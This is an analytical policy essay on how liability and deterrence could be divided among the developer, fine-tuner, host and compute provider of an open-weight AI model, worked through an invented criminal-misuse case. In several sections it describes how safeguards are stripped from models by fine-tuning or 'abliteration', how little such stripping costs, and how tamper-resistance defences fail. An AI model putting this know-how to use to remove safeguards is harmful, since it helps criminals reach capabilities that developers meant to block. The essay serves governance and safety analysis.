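# Choosing whom to punish among base developer, fine-tuner, host and compute provider

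## The links in the chain and what a punisher can threaten

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are examples. People often call such models open source, but most of their developers withhold the training code and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and users send requests to its servers.

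The developer of a closed model can watch what customers ask, refuse some requests and repair the model for everyone at once. When a model's weights are open, those powers lie with several parties, often in several countries. If someone uses the model to commit a crime, a state that wants to deter the next one has to decide whom to punish: the organisation that trained the model, the person who altered it, the platform that distributed it, the company whose chips ran it, or only the criminal. There is no settled answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, found it unclear who should be accountable when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open weights, also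 left the question open.

### One model, from training to misuse

In a hypothetical case, a company abroad, the base developer, trains a language model and publishes its weights. An anonymous fine-tuner strips out the model's safeguards and uploads the altered copy to a domestic platform, the host, which distributes it. A criminal group downloads the copy, runs it on chips rented from a compute provider, and uses it to cause $100 million of harm a year. Criminals do build on open models. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma's *Untangling AI Openness* describes WormGPT, a system built on the open model GPT-J that criminals use to write malware and phishing emails.

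The base developer has a lot of influence before release and very little after it. It picks the training data, trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, tests it, and decides whether and how to publish. It can also publish in stages. Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues write that after publication a developer can no longer monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. The developer can issue a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and the old one can't be recalled because the copies are on other people's machines. So an unexpected penalty after release can change only how the developer handles its next model.

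Fine-tuning means training a released model further on additional data. People use it to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking. It can also remove safeguards, because a model learns to refuse through training and more training can undo this. A small number of harmful examples can be enough, according to Tse and colleagues, and an attacker can get the original model to write them. Other fine-tuners edit the weights directly to suppress refusals. Uploaders often label the resulting models "abliterated" or "uncensored", and the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* puts their number on Hugging Face, a large model repository, in the thousands. One capable person can thus supply many users who lack the skill. Fine-tuners know what they meant to change and can delete their own upload, but not the copies that others have made. Missing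 safeguards do not prove bad intent, because fine-tuning on ordinary data can erode them by accident.

The host stores the files and the page that describes them. It can see which account uploaded a model, how the uploader labels it and how often people download it, but not what they do with it afterwards. It writes the terms of service and can restrict access to a model or delete it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that deletion is a significant barrier to many casual users with bad intentions, though a motivated one can still look for a copy that somebody stored or rehosted. The host also cannot rely on the original developer's use restrictions to sort models, because re-uploaded derivatives often lack them.

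The criminals could also have gone to an inference provider, a company that runs open-weight models and sells access to them. Many such companies serve the same DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or GLM model, but *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists differences in their prices, capacity, technical settings and the safety filters around the model. Every request passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts, which gives a criminal group good reason to rent bare chips instead. According to the Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop, hosts that let users run models directly on their platforms can also monitor use, much as the maker of an application can.

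A compute provider sees how much its customers use and hardly anything of what they use it for. It bills by consumption, so it already has records of which customer ran how many chips and for how long. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the sum by which a provider could turn those records into a total for each customer:

computation = peak operations per second of one chip × share of that peak in use × seconds active × number of chips

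The total would look the same for a medical assistant and a fraud. Public cloud companies have to treat customers' software as a black box, according to *Hardware-Level QoS Enforcement Features* (2025), a paper on managing shared processors. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) concludes that when customers rent hardware to run their own models, monitoring content might require advances in confidential computing, techniques for processing data without exposing it.

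A compute provider can verify customers' identities, track how much compute they use, and cut off their access. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) treats identity verification and record keeping as part of a provider's possible role in regulation. Cutting off access takes effect immediately, and *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) compares it to a bank freezing an account. But the customer keeps the model weights, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several others or move it to another jurisdiction. Some users never need a provider, since many open models run on fairly cheap hardware. The largest models need more expensive hardware, and for those, access to rented chips is a real bottleneck.

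Real companies are harder to sort than the invented ones. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) gathered over 13,000 public documents on the relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They found that the supply chain is more a network than a line, and that many firms hold several roles at once. Google, for instance, rents out computing, supplies data, trains models and sells applications. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore advise lawmakers to regulate the role a company plays in causing a harm, whatever else the company does. Roles can also change. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a person who modifies a model becomes its "provider", and takes on the corresponding duties, once the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

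### Who can punish, and with what

A deterrer is any state, coalition, regulator, prosecutor or court that threatens punishment to prevent future harm. Different deterrers can make different threats, each with its own conditions.

| Who threatens | With what | What the threat depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Courts, when victims sue | Damages | A defendant whom the victims can identify, bring to court and make pay |
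| Regulators and attorneys general | Fines and orders | A legal duty, and staff able to detect a breach of it |
| Prosecutors | Conviction, prison, criminal fines | Power over the accused, and usually proof of intent |
| States acting abroad | Sanctions, such as frozen assets and bans on doing business with the target | Assets, banks or customers within the state's power |
| States acting abroad | Export controls on chips and technology | The target's need for goods that the state controls |
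| Governments as buyers | Exclusion from procurement | The target's wish to sell to the government |

California's SB 53, for example, lets the state's attorney general sue a developer for a fine of up to $1 million if it fails to report safety incidents or follow its own safety framework. Such lawsuits and fines require an identifiable defendant within the jurisdiction, as Curl and Rozenshtein note, and in the invented case only the host plainly meets that description. The fine-tuner faces no damages, fines or prison until someone identifies it.

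A deterrer has mostly indirect means against a foreign developer. Export controls have force because few firms make advanced chips. Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates about 90 per cent of advanced chips. A state that can command those firms can hurt a developer that will never appear in its courts. American officials have already turned to chip restrictions in a dispute over an open-weight model. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build the model. Such controls are blunt, since a country without chips also loses medical research and climate modelling. States may have reason to act together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*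 (2026) describes managing open-weight misuse as a shared international interest, because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release.

### When a threat changes conduct

In the simplest model of deterrence, a party complies with a demand when

p × F > c

Here p is the chance that the party suffers the punishment if it does not comply, F is the size of the punishment, and c is the cost of complying. The expected penalty is p × F. A company that sees a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine faces an expected penalty of $100,000. It would spend $60,000 on compliance to avoid that, but it would risk the fine rather than spend $200,000.

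The condition assumes that compliance removes the risk of punishment, but often it does not. If a careful company still faces a chance q of the same punishment, it gains only (p − q) × F by taking care. A deterrer that punishes careful and careless companies equally often therefore gives neither a reason to be careful. F is also limited, because nobody can pay more than they own. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it owns too little for a penalty to make a difference.

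In the formula, a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million counts the same as a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $10 million, so a deterrer could spend less on detectives and raise the fines. Research on crime gives that policy little support. In *Deterrence*, a review of the evidence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment that follows.

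Several of the studies behind this examine sudden increases in punishment. Lee and McCrary followed offenders in Florida past their eighteenth birthday, when the adult courts take over and penalties jump, and found a drop in offending too small to distinguish from zero. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect. California's "three strikes" law did deter crime. People with two serious convictions, who risked 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than a comparable group, though the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. By contrast, a randomised trial among people who owed court-ordered fines found that the near-certain prospect of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin interprets these results as showing that each increase in an already long sentence deters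 less than the one before. He adds that people can lose friends, standing and income just from being arrested.

The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of Nagin's earlier work, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". The penalty still matters, though. The debtors paid because jail was likely and they did not want to go there, and Nagin says that certainty has to lead to a consequence unpleasant enough to deter.

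How far these findings apply to AI companies is uncertain. The subjects were debtors, young men and people with felony records. A firm with a legal department may well weigh a large fine more deliberately than they did, in which case severity would matter more. But whoever the target is, the chance of punishment is the product of the chances that someone detects the harm, investigators identify the party responsible, a court or state has power over that party, the case succeeds, and the penalty gets paid. If one of these is close to zero, no realistic fine makes up for it. Curl and Rozenshtein infer that governments may gain more from investing in monitoring and detection than from raising statutory penalties. That seems right for the anonymous fine-tuner.

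### Blame, control and incentives

People who argue about whom to punish are often answering different questions, and the answers can point to different parties. One person asks who is to blame, another who controls the harm, and a third how everyone would respond to each punishment.

Blame depends on what a party chose and what it knew. The criminals in the invented case bear the most blame, and a fine-tuner who stripped the safeguards to help them bears almost as much. The base developer's share is harder to judge, because two other parties made free and wrongful choices after it released the model and before the harm occurred. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much such intervening acts reduce an earlier party's blame.

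A party has control if it could still have changed the outcome. *Responsibility follows control*, by the founder of the web software project Drupal, argues that open weights split control among creators, distributors, product builders and users, and that each should answer for the decisions it controls. It gives the example of drink-driving, where the law punishes the driver and, in many American states, also lets victims sue a bar that served someone visibly drunk. The principle works well when a party knew enough to use its control. It helps less with the chip rental company, which could end the criminals' access within minutes of a tip-off but might be blameless until then. The base developer could be at fault for a careless release but now unable to do anything about it. A deterrer that cares mainly about prevention will look for the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented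 the harm at the lowest cost, which may not be a guilty party.

Incentives are about how a punishment affects later behavior, including that of parties who weren't punished. A host that fears heavy damages might screen uploads for stripped safeguards, or it might find screening too much trouble and delete every altered model, including the medical ones. A base developer threatened with sanctions might filter its training data better, stop publishing weights, or publish them from somewhere else. The criminals may download a different model, which criminologists call displacement. Imprisoning one member of the group could be fully deserved but barely reduce the $100 million in annual losses, while a ruinous fine on the rental company might cut the losses sharply but punish a firm that did nothing wrong.

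## Working out what each link added to the danger

The criminals in the invented case needed a capable model, someone to strip its safeguards, somewhere to download it and chips to run it on. To find out how much each added to the $100 million, whoever is deciding whom to punish has to compare the actual harm with the harm that would have happened if one party had acted differently. Nobody can observe the second figure, but researchers can estimate it fairly closely for the model itself, because they can run the original and an altered copy side by side.

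### Ability and willingness

The base developer gives a model its abilities through training and adds safeguards that limit which requests it will answer. A fine-tuner who only removes the safeguards adds no new ability, so a model that learned little chemistry will still answer chemistry questions poorly. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured models' dangerous biochemical and cyber abilities before and after removing their safeguards, and called the difference the safety gap. Across Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the gap widened as the models got larger. So a fine-tuner who does the same work on a stronger model unlocks more danger, and the extra danger comes from the abilities the developer gave it.

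A model with its safeguards intact can also help a criminal. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to keep terrorists from exploiting technology, tested this in a 2026 pilot benchmark. It sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time, and in another 15 per cent of cases they warned about the danger but still supplied the content. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would turn up. Models complied with 17 per cent of technical requests when the user declared a wish to do harm, and with 42 per cent when the same requests came from a supposed researcher. Two of the 27 models were copies that outsiders had stripped of their safeguards, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

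These figures probably understate how much intact models reveal, since the testers asked each question once and never rephrased it after a refusal. The comparison with stripped models is weak because only two were tested. Stripping can also damage a model, which may then answer every question but get many of the answers wrong. Refusal rates therefore can't be used to calculate the harm in dollars, but they do suggest that some of it would occur without a fine-tuner.

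Some fine-tuners add abilities as well. Before OpenAI decided to release its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained copies of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). An investigator could isolate such added abilities by comparing the criminals' copy with one trained only to remove its safeguards.

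For the invented case, suppose the base model would cause $20 million of harm a year with its safeguards intact. Without them, it causes the full $100 million. If this model had never existed, the same fine-tuner would have stripped the safeguards from an older, weaker model, and the criminals would have used that to cause $10 million of harm.

### Safeguards that survive tampering

The developer might have contributed less if it had built a model whose refusal training was harder to strip out, but the evidence that this can be done is discouraging. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had trained specifically to resist it. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general knowledge test. For every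 model, at least one attack pushed the harm score above 0.74. One defence lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test before any tampering, against 0.45 for the ordinary version. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, though early runs at 32 billion and 70 billion gave similar results.

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for a fine-tuner to unlock. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out biology text that might help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing kind of text. Earlier safeguards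 had generally failed within a few hundred steps. But the filter did not help when somebody put the missing information into the prompt, and none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

The computing for ten thousand steps is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing this filter would cost less than $100 for an attacker with a suitable dataset and the skill to use it. In their own experiment, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict the properties of proteins, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins. Recovering the lost performance cost about $80 in computing even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

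Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering. They repeatedly trained models against the unwanted knowledge while the models were still learning everything else, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons. In their largest model, of about 1 billion parameters, undoing this took 20 times as much text as undoing filtering alone, but that was still only about 2 million tokens, or perhaps twenty books. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) also casts some doubt on how much filtering achieved. It found that the filtered model's slower recovery can disappear after a change that takes little effort and leaves the model's behaviour the same.

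Filtering still stops people who lack the data or the skill, and for biological weapons the data may be hard to get. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but to fail for narrow topics or general tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. They leave open whether it can work where harmful and useful abilities overlap, as in hacking and cyber defence. They think enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make this difficult. If the hypothetical criminals are hackers, the developer probably knew of no reliable way to keep the safeguards in place after publishing this model, so the decision that mattered most was whether to publish a model this capable.

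### How many copies there are and who spreads them

Hosts and compute providers help a model stripped of its guardrails reach users. For *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026), ThreatDown, which sells protection against cyberattacks, searched Hugging Face's public listings for five labels, including "uncensored" and "abliterated". It found 15,865 uploads, which came to 6,644 distinct models after duplicates were merged. Hugging Face had recorded more than 22 million downloads of these models in the 30 days to 4 July 2026. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* reports that the number of new models per month rose from 75 in July 2025 to a peak of 822 in April 2026.

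ThreatDown's researchers relied on labels and did not test how the models behave. Some of the 6,644 may still refuse requests, and the count misses any model whose safeguards were removed but whose name doesn't show it. The 22 million downloads also do not equal 22 million users. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, warns that automated systems download the same files repeatedly, especially small ones, while a large service may download a model only once. A year before ThreatDown's count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified a higher total of 11,598 uncensored models by tracing how models and datasets derive from one another. Its list includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, an original release by the French company Mistral, so it evidently isn't limited to models whose safeguards somebody removed.

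To decide whom to punish, it helps to know who does what. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) distinguishes between people who strip the safeguards from models and people who repackage the stripped models. Between January 2024 and March 2026, the firm found 3,471 original stripped models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 producers made the originals, but three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies. Hugging Face could have removed about half of those copies by closing the three accounts, one of which has since disappeared from the platform along with its models. The originals would remain, along with thousands of other copies on Hugging Face and more on other registries such as Ollama.

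Convenience seems to matter more than the number of models. 10a Labs counted new software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used stripped models. These rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the biggest surge in stripped models, around the time that Ollama, which lets a developer add a model with one command, was maturing. Timing alone can't prove that Ollama caused the growth, but it suggests that a host adds to the danger mainly by making models easy to install. 10a Labs judged 25 per cent of the 1,643 projects explicitly malicious and thought that the rest could serve legitimate or malicious purposes.

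The compute provider matters mainly for the largest models. About 41 per cent of the entries in the 10a Labs data have between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on laptops and home graphics cards.

### Taking one party away

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which a defendant caused the harm if it would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the invented case, removing the base developer reduces the harm from $100 million to $10 million, a difference of $90 million. Removing the fine-tuner instead reduces it to $20 million, a difference of $80 million. The differences add up to $170 million, more than the total harm, because any harm that required both parties is counted in full against each.

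The but-for test assigns too little blame when a substitute was available. Suppose two people each set a fire, and either fire alone would have burned the house down. The house would still have burned without one of the fires, so under the test neither person caused the loss. Courts make exceptions for such cases because otherwise both people would escape liability.

A criminal group that couldn't find one fine-tuner's copy of an open-weight model could look through the work of a thousand others. Stripping safeguards from models has also become easier. After a tool released in late 2025 reduced the work to a single command, the number of new original stripped models rose from about 89 a month to about 338, by 10a Labs' count. Fine-tuners can switch base models too. Chinese models were the basis for 1 per cent of new stripped models in early 2024 and 55 per cent by the second quarter of 2025,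 largely because of Alibaba's Qwen. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's wide availability, not to a deliberate turn towards Chinese models. Some criminals don't need open weights. The criminal AI services that ThreatDown examined mostly repackaged or resold access to legitimate commercial models.

OpenAI used a comparison of this kind when deciding whether to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared maliciously trained copies of the model with other open models, and found that gpt-oss might raise biological capabilities slightly but did not substantially advance the frontier. That argument is reasonable for one release, but if every developer relies on it, many small steps can add up to a large increase in what criminals can do, with no developer answerable for more than a small part. A company that publishes a model far ahead of the rest also can't make this argument, because criminals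 have no comparable model to use instead.

### Dividing a harm that took both

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among the parties who produced it. Imagine that they arrive one at a time, and charge each with the harm that its arrival adds. Then average over every possible order. In the invented case, assuming no harm when both are absent, the calculation is short:

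| Order of arrival | Developer adds | Fine-tuner adds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, then fine-tuner | $20 million | $80 million |
| Fine-tuner, then developer | $90 million | $10 million |
| Average (the Shapley value) | $55 million | $45 million |

The developer alone accounts for $20 million of the harm and the fine-tuner alone for $10 million. The remaining $70 million required both, and the method splits it equally between them. The shares add up to the actual harm, unlike the but-for differences.

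The equal split is a convention, but the developer has to act first. Counting only that order would make the developer responsible for $20 million and the fine-tuner for $80 million. The result also depends on estimates that nobody can make with much confidence. If the older model had been good enough to cause $60 million of harm, the developer's share would drop to $30 million and the fine-tuner's would rise to $70 million. Including the host and compute provider makes estimation even harder, because four parties can form 15 combinations and the calculation needs a figure for each.

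On the original figures, neither party can attribute all the harm to the other. But a share of $55 million does not make the developer the better target, because the calculation leaves out what the developer knew, how careful it was and whether anyone can make it pay. If two companies' models do equal harm, a company that tested its model for a year gets the same share as one that did no testing.

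The share also differs from the amount of harm that a punishment would prevent. To estimate that amount, a deterrer has to compare what a party did with what it would have done under threat. Suppose a threat would have persuaded the developer to filter its training data, and the filtered model, once stripped, would have caused $70 million of harm a year instead of $100 million. The threat would then have prevented $30 million of harm a year. Threatening the fine-tuner might have prevented none, if somebody else would have uploaded a similar copy the same week.

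A second developer widens the gap between a party's share of the harm and the harm that stopping it would prevent. Suppose a rival had published an equally capable model, that the fine-tuner could have used either, and that the two models with their safeguards intact would do no more harm together than one. Removing either developer would then change nothing, so the but-for test assigns each zero. The Shapley calculation assigns each developer about $22 million and the fine-tuner about $57 million. This gives the rival the same share as the company whose model the criminals actually used, which is hard to accept as a judgement of responsibility. For prevention, it does make sense to consider the two releases together, because stopping only one would not have reduced the harm, while stopping both would have cut it from $100 million to $10 million.

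## Comparing what prevention would cost each link

Stopping both developers would have prevented $90 million of harm a year, but it would also have deprived lawful users of two good models. To choose well which link to punish, a deterrer needs to know how much harm each party could prevent and what it would have to spend or give up to do so.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this kind of comparison for car crashes and other accidents. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he defined the goal of accident law as reducing the combined cost of accidents and their prevention, as far as the law can do so fairly. Precautions are part of that total, so spending $10 million to prevent $1 million of injuries makes society worse off.

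Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned the idea into a rule for courts. A court would ask which party was best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. That party, the cheapest cost avoider, would pay for the harm even if it had done nothing wrong. When one party knows more and another can act more easily, the court would have to weigh those advantages against each other.

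Calabresi and Hirschoff repeat a thought experiment that the 1970 book used to explain the idea. An arbitrary person has to pay for every accident of a certain kind, and could save money by bribing somebody to behave more safely. The cheapest cost avoider is whoever it would be most worthwhile to bribe. In the invented case, anyone who had to pay the $100 million would want to know what the fine-tuner would accept for not uploading the stripped model, what the host would charge for screening, and how much harm each of these steps would prevent.

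Courts that look for fault ask something else. Under a well-known test named after the judge Learned Hand, a defendant was negligent if

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the size of the loss. A defendant who skipped a $5 precaution against a one-in-ten chance of a $100 accident was negligent, because the precaution cost less than the expected loss of $10. The court has to make this comparison itself, whereas under the Calabresi and Hirschoff test it only has to decide which party should have made it.

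The two tests can also lead to different precautions. In an example from Calabresi and Hirschoff, an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim could prevent it for $50. Under the traditional negligence rule, a careless victim recovers nothing, so the injurer may do nothing and expect the victim either to spend the $50 or to lose in court. The victim then prevents the accident, but this costs $45 more than necessary. If the injurer had to bear the loss, the injurer would have taken the $5 precaution.

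People often disagree about who the cheapest cost avoider is. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company running the application could have added warnings, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. For deliberate misuse, they suggest that the cheapest cost avoider may be the user, who chose to do harm. That is surely right about the criminals in the invented case, who could stop without losing anything a court would count. The other links still matter because the police may never catch the criminals.

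### What the developer can do before release

Testing a model before release prevents harm only if a bad result leads the developer to change the model or hold it back, and Curl and Rozenshtein point out that "safe enough" is difficult to define. Developers may also tune their models to pass a required test without making them safer, and long test programmes favour large companies that can afford them.

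Filtering requires staff and computing, and it can also remove knowledge that lawful users want. The same ability lets a model write phishing emails and marketing copy, and detailed knowledge of virology could help somebody build a weapon or develop a vaccine. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that measures early in the supply chain are generally blunter than later ones, since the party taking them knows less about how people will use the model. A company that runs an application can forbid one use and allow the rest, though it then has to monitor what its users do.

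Filtering therefore makes most sense for specialised knowledge that few lawful users need. It makes little sense against fraud, because the developer would have to remove the model's ability to write a persuasive letter.

Early precautions have the advantage of covering every later copy of the model. Calabresi and Hirschoff spread the cost of a precaution over all the accidents it prevents, so a $100 safety device that prevents ten equally serious accidents costs $10 per accident. Counting the whole cost of a developer's testing against one group's crimes would make testing look too expensive.

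Withholding the model would prevent the most harm but also cost the most. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that open models running on people's own machines may be the only economical way to provide phishing detection and similar protection on billions of devices. Suppose the model in the invented case is worth $500 million a year more to lawful users than the next best free model. Withholding it would prevent $90 million of harm, so each dollar of harm prevented would cost lawful users more than $5.

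Another objection to making an open-weight developer pay for harm is that it cannot charge users for the risk they create. A car manufacturer that has to pay for crashes can raise its prices, and people who would gain little from the car will stop buying it. The owner of a closed model can charge more for risky uses or turn risky customers away. But people who download free weights pay nothing, and the developer usually doesn't know who they are.

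If the developer in the invented case earns $40 million a year from selling support for the model and has to pay for all $100 million of harm, it loses $60 million a year by publishing. It will probably stop, even though lawful users gain much more from the model than criminals take from their victims. This is less of a problem if the developer is punished only for skipping a particular precaution. If it could avoid punishment by spending $12 million on testing and filtering, it would still earn $28 million and could go on publishing.

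### What the fine-tuner gives up

A fine-tuner who strips a model's safeguards on purpose can prevent some of the harm by not doing it, which takes no staff or equipment. The fine-tuner loses some reputation and perhaps some donations, while lawful users lose a model that answers everything. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the safeguard-removal tool Heretic, says the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Some lawful users, such as security researchers, may need a model that will discuss how an attack works, but they could strip a copy for themselves without publishing it.

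Fine-tuners who weaken safeguards by accident have a harder job, because they would have to test for damage they did not intend. In *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people who adapt image-generating models as a hobby or personal project. Most supported rules against explicit harms, but they had no clear way to verify a model's safety and relied largely on their own judgement and feedback from their audience. They were also unsure how to divide responsibility with the makers of the original models. A penalty for every unsafe derivative would punish these people as well as those who remove safeguards deliberately.

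### What a host can screen and remove

Hugging Face already has rules it could use against models built for crime. Its content policy prohibits content designed to disrupt systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that generates malicious code. It also requires uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that others will use their models to produce child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, records these rules in *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Another clause lets Hugging Face act against content outside the listed categories, though ConductAtlas notes that it doesn't define the criteria.

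The word "designed" is hard to apply because a model without safeguards will write malware even if its maker did not intend it to. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader, Audnai, had marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The site left up another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same account, which users can download after accepting conditions. Audnai says this model refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests.

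If Hugging Face was going by the label, it did so inconsistently. Another account still offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity", whose creators claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types). The company did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not others. These descriptions may be accurate. In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 per cent of attempts and, in separate tests with its safeguards removed, complied with every harmful request.

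By searching for labels and enforcing its rules consistently, a host could remove the most openly criminal models at almost no cost, but uploaders would soon choose less obvious names. GitHub's policy depends more on use. It bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks already causing harm, but makes allowance for tools that also have a legitimate purpose. This spares security researchers, but the host may have to wait for an attack before it can act.

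Hosts also learn about bad models from users. Someone who reports a repository on Hugging Face has to give a reason, and according to the site's *Moderation* documentation, the report opens a public discussion. User reports cost the company little, but the uploader can read them too, and few people will report a model they came to the site to find.

Automatic scanning for malicious code protects people who download a model from viruses hidden in the file, but it doesn't show whether the model will write a virus when asked. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, explains that a company called Protect AI scans models on the Hugging Face site for such code.

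The host has to run the model to find that out. For some harms, a crude test would be enough. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that a European watchdog tried nine of the top image tools on the site and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3 per cent of tools had any moderation. For language models, a host could send each new upload a fixed set of harmful requests and count the refusals. The cost would rise with the number and size of the models.

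Errors in testing would add to a host's costs. Suppose a host receives 100,000 uploads a month, of which 1,000 are stripped models, and its test catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It would correctly flag 900 models and wrongly flag 1,980. The host would then have to pay staff to check all 2,880 by hand or delete more than two harmless models for every dangerous one. Curl and Rozenshtein raise the same problem for large online platforms, where even a low error rate affects millions of transactions.

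Deletion also leaves copies elsewhere untouched. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that when the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, users organised to save them and upload them to Hugging Face. Some models never appear on a public site. Of the 19 creators Kang and colleagues interviewed, 12 shared models in private groups on the chat service Discord, and six of those listed no other outlet.

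### Companies that provide access and computing

Stout suggests that the firms providing access to models may be the least-cost avoiders (also called cheapest cost avoiders). The main example is distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious sign-ups, payments and query patterns long before a regulator could notice anything. Stout adds that if governments restrict open models but tolerate weak security at closed-model companies, those companies will have less reason to improve it.

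Those companies are better placed than anyone else to notice such abuse, but they still have to recognise it. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had harvested more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which one busy customer could produce, so the pattern would have been much easier to see across many accounts than within one.

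The same reasoning applies to inference providers, but only until somebody downloads the weights, so it works best for models that nobody can download. Stout observes that weights cost almost nothing to copy and have already spread around the world, and treats this as a reason not to restrict them. But it also means that criminals whom an inference provider turns away can run the same model on their own machines. If a tenth of the harm in the invented case passed through inference providers, even perfect policing there could prevent no more than $10 million of that harm.

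US administrations have tried to make compute providers check who their customers are. Curl and Rozenshtein trace the effort to a 2021 executive order, expanded in 2023 by a second order that has since been rescinded. The plans would have required providers to notify the government when foreign customers used more than a certain amount of computing.

A threshold of that kind suits a company training a large new model, but a criminal group running a finished model may need only a few chips and never reach it. Checking every small customer would cover such groups, but it would cost much more, and criminals could still use a stolen identity or a front company. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that detailed tracking could expose customers' trade secrets, and that officials could misuse a power to cut off computing against companies they dislike.

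### The costs in the invented case

In the invented case, suppose each party takes its precautions while the others change nothing. The developer spends $12 million a year on testing, filtering and a staged release. Filtering prevents the $30 million of harm estimated earlier, and the other measures prevent another $10 million. The host spends $3 million on testing uploads and reviewing the results. The compute provider spends $8 million on checking customers, but this has little effect because the criminals can use other hardware.

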